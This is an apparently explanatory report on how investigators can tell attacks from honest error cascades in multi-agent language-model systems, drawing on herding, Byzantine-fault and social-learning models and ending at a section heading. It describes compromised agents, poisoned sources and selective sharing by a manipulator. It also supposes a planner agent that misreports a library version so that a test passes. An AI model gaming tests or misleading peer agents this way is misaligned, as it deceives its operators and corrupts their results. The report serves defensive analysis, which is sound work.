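# Telling attacks from honest error cascades in multi-agent AI systems

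## The kinds of failure that have to be told apart

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or share records while they work on a task. Here, an agent is a language model with its own instructions, memory and tools. Agents build on what the others have written, so one agent's false claim can spread until most of the group accepts it. Sometimes an attacker planted the claim, and sometimes an honest agent made a mistake that the others copied. A cascade is the spread of a claim through the group, whatever started it. An honest error cascade is one in which the claim is false and no one intends to deceive.

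Attacks and honest error cascades can leave very similar records. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes how an honest cascade develops. Later agents accept one agent's inconsistent output as a premise, and the resulting failures are hard to detect or attribute.

### Three ways of joining agents

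The Princeton group was answering NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which the US standards agency officially describes these systems. An agent system has at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide a single agent into an underlying model, a role, a memory, and external tools such as a search engine. An honest mistake can start in any of these four parts, and an attacker can tamper with any of them.

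In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues had three agents speak in a fixed order for up to five turns. In one version, the agents voted after the third turn and continued if the vote was tied. In the other, the last speaker's final answer became the group's answer.

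In a pipeline, each agent does one stage of the work and passes the result to the next. The third arrangement is a shared board or memory that all the agents read and write. An entry can remain there after the run that produced it ends, and a later reader may not know which agent wrote it.

A multi-agent system's layout affects how far a mistake spreads. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that injected 15 types of fault into multi-agent systems. Linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable. Designs that go back over earlier work were resilient, scoring 79 to 91 percent, and shared message pools gave a 25 percent advantage by neutralising memory faults. A pool that restores a lost fact would presumably also preserve a false one. One of the injected faults was blind trust between agents, under which GPT-5 scored 6.3 percent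 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 percent. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5's strict compliance. Such compliance is honest, but it is enough to spread a false claim.

### One false claim from two origins

Suppose three agents form a pipeline to build a small program. A planner reads the project's documentation and lists what the program needs, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer checks it before release. The program depends on Larch, an imaginary software library. It should use Larch 3, because the older Larch 2 has a security hole.

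The first run involves no attack. The documentation has a table with one row for the current release and one for the previous, and the planner copies from the wrong row. It writes that the project requires Larch 2. The coder installs Larch 2, writes code for it and repeats the requirement in a comment. The reviewer compares the coder's file with the planner's list, finds that they agree, and records the version as confirmed. Three records now support the claim, but all three come from the planner's mistake.

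In the second run, an adversary wants the security hole in the finished program and has gained control of the planner's instructions. The planner writes the same sentence as before. The coder and the reviewer are the same honest agents, and they do the same things with the same text.

A little notation makes the point exact. Let *m* be the planner's message and *L* everything that the coder and the reviewer write afterwards. If those two agents see only *m* and their own unchanged instructions and files, then

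P(*L* | *m*, attack) = P(*L* | *m*, honest slip).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ in wording, but once the investigator has *m*, *L* is equally probable with or without an attack. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is under an attack than without one, is therefore 1 for *L*. A hundred further messages that build on the planner's sentence would leave it at 1. The equality fails if the attacker also does something downstream, such as sending the coder a second message. It also doesn't apply to the upstream evidence, which consists of the planner's instructions, the table it read, and the logs of who changed either.

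Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a similar example, a false claim that a project depends on "pandas-v2", to define when an agent has adopted a falsehood. One test is whether the agent's output entails the claim. The other is whether the output relies on it, so that the agent's conclusion or action would fail without it. Code that works only with Larch 2 meets the second test even if it never names the library, while a message that mentions the claim in order to reject it meets neither. Xie and colleagues then take the average probability, across all *n* agents, that an agent has adopted the claim at round *t*:

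S(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*t*).

A false consensus exists when S stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. Requiring several rounds separates a settled false belief from a temporary one. The equations for the spread have terms for who reads whom, how readily agents take up a claim and how quickly they drop it, but no term for intent.

The reviewer's part in the Larch story is realistic. Becker and colleagues describe a digital forensics test by Trivedi in which language models read an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation rested on an unsupported premise about Windows 10's default settings. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, even though they had the knowledge to object.

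### Six cases

The ways a group can come to hold a claim like the one about Larch differ in where the claim began, how it reached the other agents, and whether anyone meant to mislead.

| Case | Where the claim began | How it reached the others | Did anyone mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error cascade | An honest agent's mistake, or a source that is simply wrong | Other agents read it and reused it | No |
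| Shared error | Several agents' separate but identical mistakes | It did not travel; each agent produced it alone | No |
| Honest agent reading a poisoned source | A page, file, tool output or memory entry that an adversary altered | The agent passed it on in good faith | Yes, but none of the agents did |
| Compromised agent | An agent under an adversary's control | Through that agent's messages | Yes, the adversary |
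| Misled agent | Another agent or a source | The misled agent adopted it and may pass it on | Not this agent; whoever started it may have |
| Agent misbehaving on its own account | An agent pursuing an aim its operators did not give it | Through that agent's messages | No outsider; the agent itself possibly did |

A shared error is easy to mistake for a cascade because both end with agents agreeing on a wrong answer. If three agents run on one model and all misread the same table, they agree without having copied one another. Majority voting is a poor defence against shared errors because it works best when members fail independently, and three agents on one model are far from independent. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, assumed that replicated servers fail independently and described what would justify that assumption under attack. Each server should run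 different code and a different operating system, and have its own root password and administrator.

An adversary who poisons a source manipulates what an agent reads, so the system is compromised even though every agent in it is honest. Becker and colleagues call a group benign when its agents follow the protocol and do not try to deceive one another, even if some of them have read something false. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B with false passages written by a language model. A passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43. In debates where one agent of three had read such a passage, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30 to 64 percent of cases, so exposure to a false source and adoption of its claim need separate records. The agent usually cannot know whether a page is poisoned or merely out of date.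 If the Larch table were merely out of date, the same faithful copying would start an honest cascade.

A misled agent is one that passes on a false claim, whether the claim began as an attack or an honest error. The coder is misled in both runs of the Larch story. Some papers call such agents infected. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as infected if the attacker does not control it, its answer was sound at the start, and by a later round it has shifted to what the attacker wanted. Misled agents matter because they go on spreading the claim. Zhou and colleagues compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with the misled agents, using models including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B. After three rounds, the attack success rate was higher under the first defence, by 11 percent for attacks through memory and 30 percent for attacks through tools.

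NIST lists the risk in the last row of the table separately from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors. A model that nobody has compromised may still do damage, for instance through specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but missing its purpose. For example, the planner might find the right version, see that Larch 3 would fail an automated test, and report Larch 2 as the requirement so that the test would pass. Nobody would have attacked the system, but "honest mistake" would not be a good description either. Whether the planner meant to mislead depends on what counts as an intention in a language model. An investigator can ask the narrower question of whether the planner's working notes contain the correct version.

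Existing lists of risks do not separate these cases. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, has separate entries for memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents, but one incident can be all three. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives a one-line definition of a rogue agent that includes both compromised and misaligned agents, so the label does not show whether an outsider was involved. The taxonomy in Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by effect into security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures, which harm users or society. That is a sensible way to rank damage, but it puts both runs of the Larch story in the same category.

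### Malicious faults and Byzantine faults

Engineers drew the distinction by intent long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. A failure is a departure from correct service that the user receives. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which implies that people infer faults from the errors and failures they observe. In the honest Larch run, the planner's misreading is the fault, the false requirement in the records is the error, and the release of a program with a security hole is the failure.

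The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including the objective of the people involved. A fault is malicious if it comes from someone who aims to harm the system. Other faults are non-malicious, and include both mistakes, which people make unknowingly, and bad decisions, which they make deliberately without seeing the harm. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish incompetence from accident, and remark that recognising incompetence may take a board of inquiry or a court. Because these categories concern human objectives, an agent that misbehaves on its own account has no obvious place in the taxonomy.

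Their account of vulnerability implies that a single failure can involve both an attack and an accident. An external fault can harm a system only if an internal fault lets it through, and the internal fault is typically an innocent flaw. The Larch reviewer compares one agent's notes with another's and never opens the documentation. Nobody designed that weakness to help an attacker, but it lets through both the planted claim and the honest mistake. Proving that an attack occurred would therefore not show that the checking was adequate.

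A second tradition ignores the cause of a failure. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how the working parts of a computer system can agree when other parts send conflicting information. They described the parts as generals, some of them traitors. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. If the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports that the order was "retreat", either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. With unsigned messages, tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

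The traitors in the Byzantine generals problem stand for any malfunctioning component, malicious or not. The term "Byzantine fault" comes from this problem and usually means arbitrary behaviour whatever its cause, although Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users. Castro and Liskov cited both malicious attacks and software errors as reasons to protect against Byzantine faults, and added operator mistakes in a later version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*.

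Even in this tradition, the cause of a failure matters when choosing how to sign messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages make the problem much easier, provided no one can forge a signature. A simple numerical code is enough to protect against random malfunction, because a broken processor would produce a valid signature only by luck. The designer needs cryptography to prevent forgery by what they called a "malicious intelligence".

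Language models fit the Byzantine framework imperfectly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical theory assumes deterministic, verifiable components and a fixed number of bad ones, whereas agents behave differently from run to run and the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The point about determinism holds for at least one major protocol, Castro and Liskov's, which requires every copy of a service to produce the same result from the same state and input. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions. Disagreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has compromised either one.

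Failure to agree is also weak evidence of an attack. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B tried to agree on a number, and no agent had a stake in which number was chosen. Adding a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. But groups without one also failed, more often with the smaller model and in larger groups, and just mentioning in the instructions that Byzantine agents might be present made agreement harder to reach.

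In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) restore the older distinction within the Byzantine category, between faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, and adversarial agents, which do not follow it. They assume, without testing, that other agents cannot tell the two apart. They also call faulty agents temporarily Byzantine, because further rounds of discussion may correct them. Their results support this only modestly. They tested their proposed protocol in groups of seven that included one adversary and two weak but honest agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weak agents began with 22 to 26 percent of a set of mathematics problems correct and finished with 26 to 38 percent, depending on the network.

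A Byzantine protocol can ignore the cause of a failure because its job is to keep the sound components in agreement. The people who run the system need to know the cause to decide what to do next. If an agent was compromised, they need to remove it and investigate how the adversary got in and what else the adversary touched. After an honest cascade, removing the planner achieves little because a fresh copy of the same model may well misread the same table. The remedy is better checking, starting with a reviewer that opens the documentation. Mistaking an attack for an honest error leaves the adversary in place. If operators make the opposite mistake, they spend days looking for an intruder while the reviewer keeps confirming whatever the planner writes.

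## How a false belief spreads when every agent is honest

People who are honest and perfectly rational can all make the same wrong choice, even when their combined evidence clearly favours the right one. This is one of the best-known results in social learning theory, which economists developed to study how people form beliefs by watching others or talking to them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) reached it independently.

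Banerjee's example has 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first person's tip must have been. It cancels the second person's own tip for B, which leaves only the 51 percent chance that A is better, so the second person goes to A too. Since the second person would have gone to A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up in A. If the second person had followed the tip for B, everyone after that would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to the others a "herd externality".

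### Agents that answer in turn

Bikhchandani and colleagues start with a simpler version, in which there are two options, equally likely at the outset. In the question about Larch, the imaginary software library, suppose agents must say whether a project requires Larch 2 or Larch 3, and the right answer is Larch 3. Each agent reads a different page of the documentation, and each page is independently right 70 percent of the time. What an agent learns from its page is its private signal. The agents answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers but not the pages behind them.

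By Bayes' rule, a page that says Larch 3 multiplies the odds in favour of Larch 3 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a page that says Larch 2 divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If an agent knows of *a* pages for Larch 3 and *b* pages for Larch 2, the odds for Larch 3 are

(7/3)^(*a* − *b*).

When the counts are equal, assume that the agent goes with its own page, which is also Banerjee's rule for ties.

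The first agent announces the answer on its page, so the second agent can infer what was on that page. If the two pages agree, the second agent gives the same answer. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced and the tie rule makes the second agent announce the answer on its own page. In both cases, its announcement reveals which answer was on its page.

If the first two agents disagreed, their pages cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they agreed, their answer has a lead of two. The third agent's page can reduce that lead to one but cannot remove it, so the agent repeats the answer whatever its page shows. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third announcement and does the same, as does every later agent. This is called herding, where agents follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call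 it an informational cascade, but this report uses "cascade" more broadly to mean any spread of a claim.

The first two pages are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two agents start afresh. The probability that the herd is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5 percent.

Only about 1.3 percent of lines reach the eleventh agent without a herd. Joining a herd makes an agent more likely to be right, since the herd is wrong 15.5 percent of the time and the agent's own page is wrong 30 percent of the time. But the group wastes most of its evidence, and a herd of 101 agents is still wrong 15.5 percent of the time. If the agents voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong 7.8 percent of the time with eleven agents and less than 0.01 percent of the time with 101.

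The result depends on how agents break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have agents toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and their formula gives a wrong herd about 24.7 percent of the time. The coin may lead the second agent to repeat the first answer, which creates a lead of two answers supported by only one page. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that a little overconfidence would help. A second agent that overrates its own evidence never tosses the coin, so the others can infer that evidence from its announcement.

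Now suppose that an attacker secretly controls the first agent and makes it announce Larch 2 every time. The second agent's page also says Larch 2 with probability 0.3, and in that case a wrong herd starts at once. Otherwise the first two announcements cancel, and the rest of the line has the usual 15.5 percent chance of going wrong. The total is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155 ≈ 40.9 percent.

A wrong herd is thus only about 2.6 times as likely with this attacker as without one. That is the likelihood ratio for someone who knows only that the group ended up wrong, and the probability of an attack also depends on how common attacks are. For someone who reads the full transcript and sees that the first announcement was wrong, the ratio is about 3.3, because that announcement is wrong in every attacked run and in 30 percent of honest runs. Later announcements don't raise the ratio, because an honest agent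 that has read a bad page affects the others exactly as the compromised agent does. The same was true in the Larch pipeline, and it holds here even though every later agent has its own evidence.

In this model, an attacker who controls the first two agents is certain to start a wrong herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that if an agent breaks with an established herd, the others carry on as if it had followed the herd. Dissenting late therefore achieves nothing, whether the dissenter is an attacker or an honest agent that has read an accurate page.

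Reputation can matter as much as position. Suppose the first agent's page is right 71 percent of the time, and everyone knows it. Every later agent then defers to the first, even when its own page disagrees. The whole group depends on one page and is wrong 29 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as a group of slightly weaker agents. Some courts have avoided this by having junior judges vote first, and the 2021 survey gives the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, as an example. A designer who lets the most capable model speak first does the opposite, and also lets an attacker mislead the whole group by capturing that one agent.

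| Who announces first | Chance of a wrong herd |
|---|---|
| Honest agents, each right 70 percent of the time | 15.5% |
| An honest agent known to be right 71 percent of the time, then the others | 29% |
| One secretly compromised agent, then honest agents | 40.9% |
| Two secretly compromised agents | 100% |
| One secretly compromised agent that the others think is right 71 percent of the time | 100% |

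People behave roughly as the model predicts, at least in a laboratory. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed the urn and earned money for a correct guess. A single draw pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. In 56 rounds of the main version, one urn had enough of a lead in the earlier guesses to make herding rational. Herds formed in 41 of those rounds, and some of them chose the wrong urn. Some participants trusted their own draw even when, under the model, they should have followed the crowd. Doing so lowers their earnings on average but helps later participants. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment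 and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others. They again saw substantial cascades.

### How herds break

A herd rests on very little evidence, even though the number of agents who agree makes it look reliable. When the lead reaches two, a rational observer should give the leading answer a probability of 84.5 percent. That probability stays the same after a thousand more agents repeat the answer, because none of them adds any evidence.

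Suppose the agents have settled on Larch 2, and then everyone receives one more page, no better than the others, that says Larch 3. Larch 2's lead drops from two to one, so the next agent's own page matters again. With probability 0.7 that page says Larch 3, and the agent's announcement erases the lead. With probability 0.3 it says Larch 2, and the herd resumes. The group still ends up wrong 40.9 percent of the time, the same as when the attacker spoke first, because the wrong answer has a lead of one in both cases. If two public pages in a row say Larch 3, the chance of a wrong herd falls to 15.5 percent, and with three it falls to 4.7 percent.

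In the original version, with coin tosses, even weaker evidence can break a herd of any length. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal slightly less informative than one person's private signal can be enough, since the herd may rest on only one private signal and a coin toss. They also calculated that a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75 percent of the time ends in the correct herd with probability 0.81 if there is no public information. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

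Conformity that has other causes does not have this weakness. If people agree because they fear punishment or gain from doing what others do, each new follower makes the agreement harder to break. An investigator may therefore learn something about why a group agrees by giving it one good correction and watching the response. But the prediction that a correction will break a cascade holds only if the agents know that most of the messages they have seen are repetition.

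The model also assumes that no one receives very strong evidence. A page that is right 70 percent of the time cannot change the odds by more than a factor of 7/3. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, dropped this assumption and let private signals vary in strength. In a 1996 version of the paper, they proved that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals is bounded. If it is unbounded, someone will eventually receive evidence strong enough to reject a false answer, however large its lead. Others will see the dissent and infer that the evidence was strong.

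Correction of this kind can be slow. Smith and Sørensen found that when a correct herd is inevitable, the average time before it starts is infinite unless some signals settle the matter outright. A Larch agent that can install both versions and test them for the security hole can get such a signal, so it doesn't have to depend on a page that is right 70 percent of the time. Whether a group of agents can correct itself may depend less on its size than on whether any member can run a test like that and does so.

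Smith and Sørensen also found that people with different preferences may never settle on one answer. The history of choices can stop being informative, so that people of each type keep splitting between two actions forever, which they call confounded learning. A group of agents with different instructions might do the same. If so, lasting disagreement, like agreement, would not be a sign of an attack.

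### Repeated averaging on a network

Agents in a debate speak more than once and can revise what they said. The usual model for this comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974. Each agent has a numerical belief, and in every round it replaces that belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it can see, usually including its own. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1, then the beliefs in round *t* are

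*p*(*t*) = *T* *p*(*t* − 1).

If every agent can reach every other through some chain of listeners, and the beliefs do not cycle, the agents converge on a single number, which is a weighted average of their starting beliefs. The weight on an agent's starting belief is that agent's influence, and an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents listen to it.

In a simple example, eleven agents estimate how many records in a database are faulty. The true number is 100. One agent is a hub that all the others read. It has made an honest mistake and starts at 150, while the other ten start at 100. In each round, every agent updates its estimate to a weighted average of its own and those it reads. The hub puts a weight of 0.9 on its own estimate and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others. Each of the others puts 0.4 on the hub's estimate and 0.6 on its own. After one round the hub is at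 145 and the others are at 120. After two rounds they are at 142.5 and 130, and after three at 141.25 and 135. The estimates converge on 140, so the group keeps four-fifths of the hub's error even though ten of the eleven agents started with the right answer.

The figure of four-fifths comes from a formula in Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. If the hub gives a total weight of δ to the others, and each of them gives the hub a weight of *w*, the hub's influence is

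*w* / (*w* + δ) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so the group would still end up at 140 with ten thousand followers instead of ten. If all eleven agents had weighted one another equally, they would have reached 104.5 after a single round.

In Golub and Jackson's model, agents start with independent estimates that are right on average, and a growing group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. A hub can violate this condition, but so can an agent with few direct readers. In one of their examples, the agents form a chain and each gives most of its weight to the agent before it. If that weight is 80 percent and the other 20 percent goes to the agent after it, the first agent has about 75 percent of the influence in a long chain, though only one other agent reads it directly. A pipeline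 with a little feedback has much the same structure.

In this model, how quickly a group agrees doesn't indicate whether it is right. A large group reaches the right answer at once if everyone weights everyone equally. If everyone listens only to one agent, the group agrees just as fast, but on whatever that agent initially believed. Golub and Jackson also give examples of slow groups, some accurate and some not.

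*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers groups in which some members start with no opinion. A well-placed member's opinion may then spread across much of the network before other opinions arrive, and the final belief may reflect only a fraction of the available evidence. This seems closer to many agent systems, where one agent does the reading and the rest wait for it. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2010) gives a more hopeful result. Its agents keep combining their neighbours' views with their own observations, and under mild assumptions they learn the truth, even if the most persuasive agents are the least informed. A hub's early error matters much less if the other agents keep making their own observations.

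Averaging also leads agents to count the same evidence more than once. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term persuasion bias for people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. Suppose an agent's own page gives the answer as Larch 3, and three peers tell it that the answer is Larch 2. All three are repeating one page that is as reliable as the agent's own. The agent should be undecided, since it has one page on each side. If it treats the three peers as independent, it counts three pages against one and gives Larch 2 a probability of 84.5 percent. With ten peers repeating that page, the probability rises to 99.95 percent.

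A group that double counts evidence is harder to correct than a rational herd. An agent that has counted one page ten times needs ten contrary pages before it is undecided again. An honest group can therefore refuse to accept a correction, so a refusal does not establish that an attacker is at work.

### Forceful agents and selective sharing

A manipulator can exploit double counting without joining the conversation. Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2019), in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, model a biased newspaper that wants people to vote for the government. Every voter receives the newspaper's report and an independent private signal. The voters then exchange information on social media and neglect the correlation in what they hear. Although they are all honest, they can mistake a report from one biased source for agreement among many.

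Other models put the manipulator inside the network. In *Spread of (Mis)information in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2010) model agents who meet in pairs. Normally, both adopt the average of their two beliefs, but a forceful agent can shift the other agent's belief while keeping its own. In the model, even forceful agents sometimes learn from others, so the group still reaches a consensus. The consensus belief depends partly on chance and can differ from the average of the starting beliefs. Acemoglu et al. use that difference to measure misinformation and derive limits on its size.

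In the database example, the honest hub gave the other agents a weight of 0.1. If it is more forceful and gives them only 0.01, its influence rises from 80 percent to about 98 percent, and the group converges on 148.8. If it gives them zero weight, it is completely stubborn and the group converges on 150. An attacker who wants the group to believe 150 would choose zero.

But a forceful agent need not be malicious. In the Larch pipeline, the planner writes its list and receives nothing from the coder or the reviewer, so its position in the pipeline makes it completely stubborn in both runs. An honest agent might also be stubborn because its instructions tell it to defend a position, or because it cannot see the others' replies. Acemoglu and colleagues' equations depend on which agents influence which, and would be the same for a lying agent as for an honest one that cannot receive messages.

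A manipulator can also mislead without saying anything false. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) simulated scientists testing whether a new treatment was better than an established one. The scientists ran trials, shared their results and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers ran no trials but heard from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who wanted them to reject the new treatment although it was better. In one version, the propagandist passed on only those genuine results that happened to favour the old treatment. The policymakers could become convinced that the old treatment was better even while the scientists converged on the correct conclusion.

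Suppose the new treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients will have four or fewer successes about 17 percent of the time by chance, so fifty honest trials would produce about eight misleading results. Suppose the policymaker receives those eight, each with four successes, and hears directly from two scientists whose trials each had six. The policymaker must decide whether the treatment's success rate is 60 percent or 40 percent. Each trial with four successes multiplies the odds for 40 percent by 2.25, and each trial with six divides them by 2.25. Starting from even odds, the policymaker ends up with odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, even though every reported result was genuine.

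Larger trials make this much harder, while checking each message for truth would not help. With 100 patients per trial, fewer than 2 percent of trials would show the new treatment succeeding less than half the time, so the propagandist would have very little to pass on.

An honest agent can also report selectively. An agent that tests software might have instructions to report only failures so that its messages stay short. If the next agent assumes that it is seeing a fair sample, it will draw the same false conclusion as the policymaker. Anyone who has all fifty results can see that the agent left some out, but may not be able to tell why.

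### What an observer could measure

In these models, the most noticeable features of a false consensus are poor evidence of whether an attacker caused it. A wrong answer, a large majority, rapid agreement and growing confidence all occur without an attacker. Confidence grows because agents that double count evidence become surer with every repetition. A single agent's large influence is suspicious only if the network does not explain it, and an investigator can often calculate in advance how much influence an honest agent in that position would have.

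Repeated runs are more informative than any single run. In the sequential model, a compromised first agent raises the rate of wrong herds from 15.5 percent to 40.9 percent. One wrong herd is not enough to tell which rate applies, but a few hundred runs could be. If the first agent gives a wrong answer to five separate questions, and an honest agent would be wrong on each with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio for an attack is about 400. This assumes that honest errors are independent, but an honest agent with one persistent misunderstanding could get all five wrong for the same reason.

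Another possible sign is a mismatch between what an agent has read and what it announces. In the sequential model, an honest first agent always announces the answer on its page. If, according to the records, its page gave Larch 3 and it announced Larch 2, something other than honest inference has happened. The same mismatch in the fifth agent would mean much less, because rational agents in a herd honestly announce answers that contradict their own evidence. The comparison is therefore most useful for the agent that started the claim, since it had no one to follow.

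How an agent responds to contrary evidence is a weaker sign, because honest agents can also be forceful. It becomes more useful if the investigator knows how much weight the agent normally gives to others. In the database example, an honest hub with a δ of 0.1 moves from 150 to 145 in the first round. If it stays at 150, its behaviour has changed, although a broken connection could also be the cause.

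Selective sharing leaves a different kind of evidence. If an agent shares eight of fifty trials, and all eight favour the same side, the investigator can compare them with the other forty-two. In the example, eight trials picked at random would all have four or fewer successes less than one time in a million, so random sampling is not a believable explanation. The agent's instructions are also evidence, because an instruction to report failures might explain the selection.

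### Where the assumptions may fail for language models

The sequential model assumes that each agent's evidence is independent. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same errors, and counting their judgments as independent would then overstate the evidence behind a consensus.

The people in the 1992 models also know the order in which everyone spoke, how reliable each person's signal is and how the others reason, and they use this to work out which announcements contain new evidence. A language model that reads a long transcript may have none of this information, and might not use it correctly if it did. If it counts repetitions as new evidence, its beliefs will be less fragile than the theory of rational herds predicts. If it gives too much weight to its own first answer, it will herd less than a rational agent would, and the group may benefit.

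Language model agents can also share the evidence behind their answers. An agent can quote the page it read, which lets the others weigh the evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that when people can see all the earlier signals as well as the earlier choices, evidence continues to accumulate and the group eventually settles on the right answer. Asking agents to quote their sources should move a system in that direction. But an agent can write a plausible justification for an answer it copied, and a reader might mistake that justification for new evidence.

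Averaging models make a different assumption, that an agent takes in everything it has access to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that this is wrong for language models, whose attention is limited and tends to concentrate on a few prominent sources. They replace the visible network with one that records how much each source actually influences each reader. A parameter, the attention width, controls how strongly readers favour the most prominent sources. To measure the result, they use the effective sample size,

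*N* = 1 / Σ *q*ᵢ²,

where *q*ᵢ is the weight of agent *i*'s starting belief in the final estimate. This is the number of equally weighted independent agents that would give an equally precise estimate. For the database example, it is about 1.6, so the eleven agents are worth little more than one and a half.

Liu and colleagues replaced the language models with a simplified mathematical model and proved that if agents attend narrowly enough to one dominant source, the effective sample size stays at 8 or below, however many agents there are. Very wide attention makes every agent count equally only if influence can run both ways along every link and every agent has the same number of links. A diagram of who can read whom may therefore make a group look much better informed than it is.

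Finally, the prediction that herds are fragile assumes that agents follow others only in order to be right. Language models have also learned from training to follow instructions and be agreeable, so they may go along with a group for reasons that new evidence does not remove. In experiments with 13 language models, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, 2026) found that cascades among the models were less self-correcting than cascades among people.

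## Measuring herding among language models with no attacker

To distinguish herding from independent agreement, an experimenter needs to know what the same agents choose when they cannot see one another, and what happens when the group restarts from scratch.

### Parallel worlds

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment with both features, known as Music Lab. The experimenters divided participants among nine online "worlds", where they could listen to the same 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In one world, people saw only the songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and had no contact with the others.

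The independent world shows which songs people prefer when nobody influences them. The same process starts from scratch in each of the eight influence worlds, so large differences between them come from chance and its consequences rather than from the songs.

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab for language models. They created 48 songs with an AI music generator, so the songs could not have been in any model's training data, and the agents read titles and lyrics instead of hearing the music. The agents had personas, each with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. Each agent looked through the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn. The agents exchanged no messages.

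Each model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the counts appeared beside the titles, which were in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the most recommended titles also came first. That makes 12,960 agents for each model and 168,480 for all 13.

### Divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

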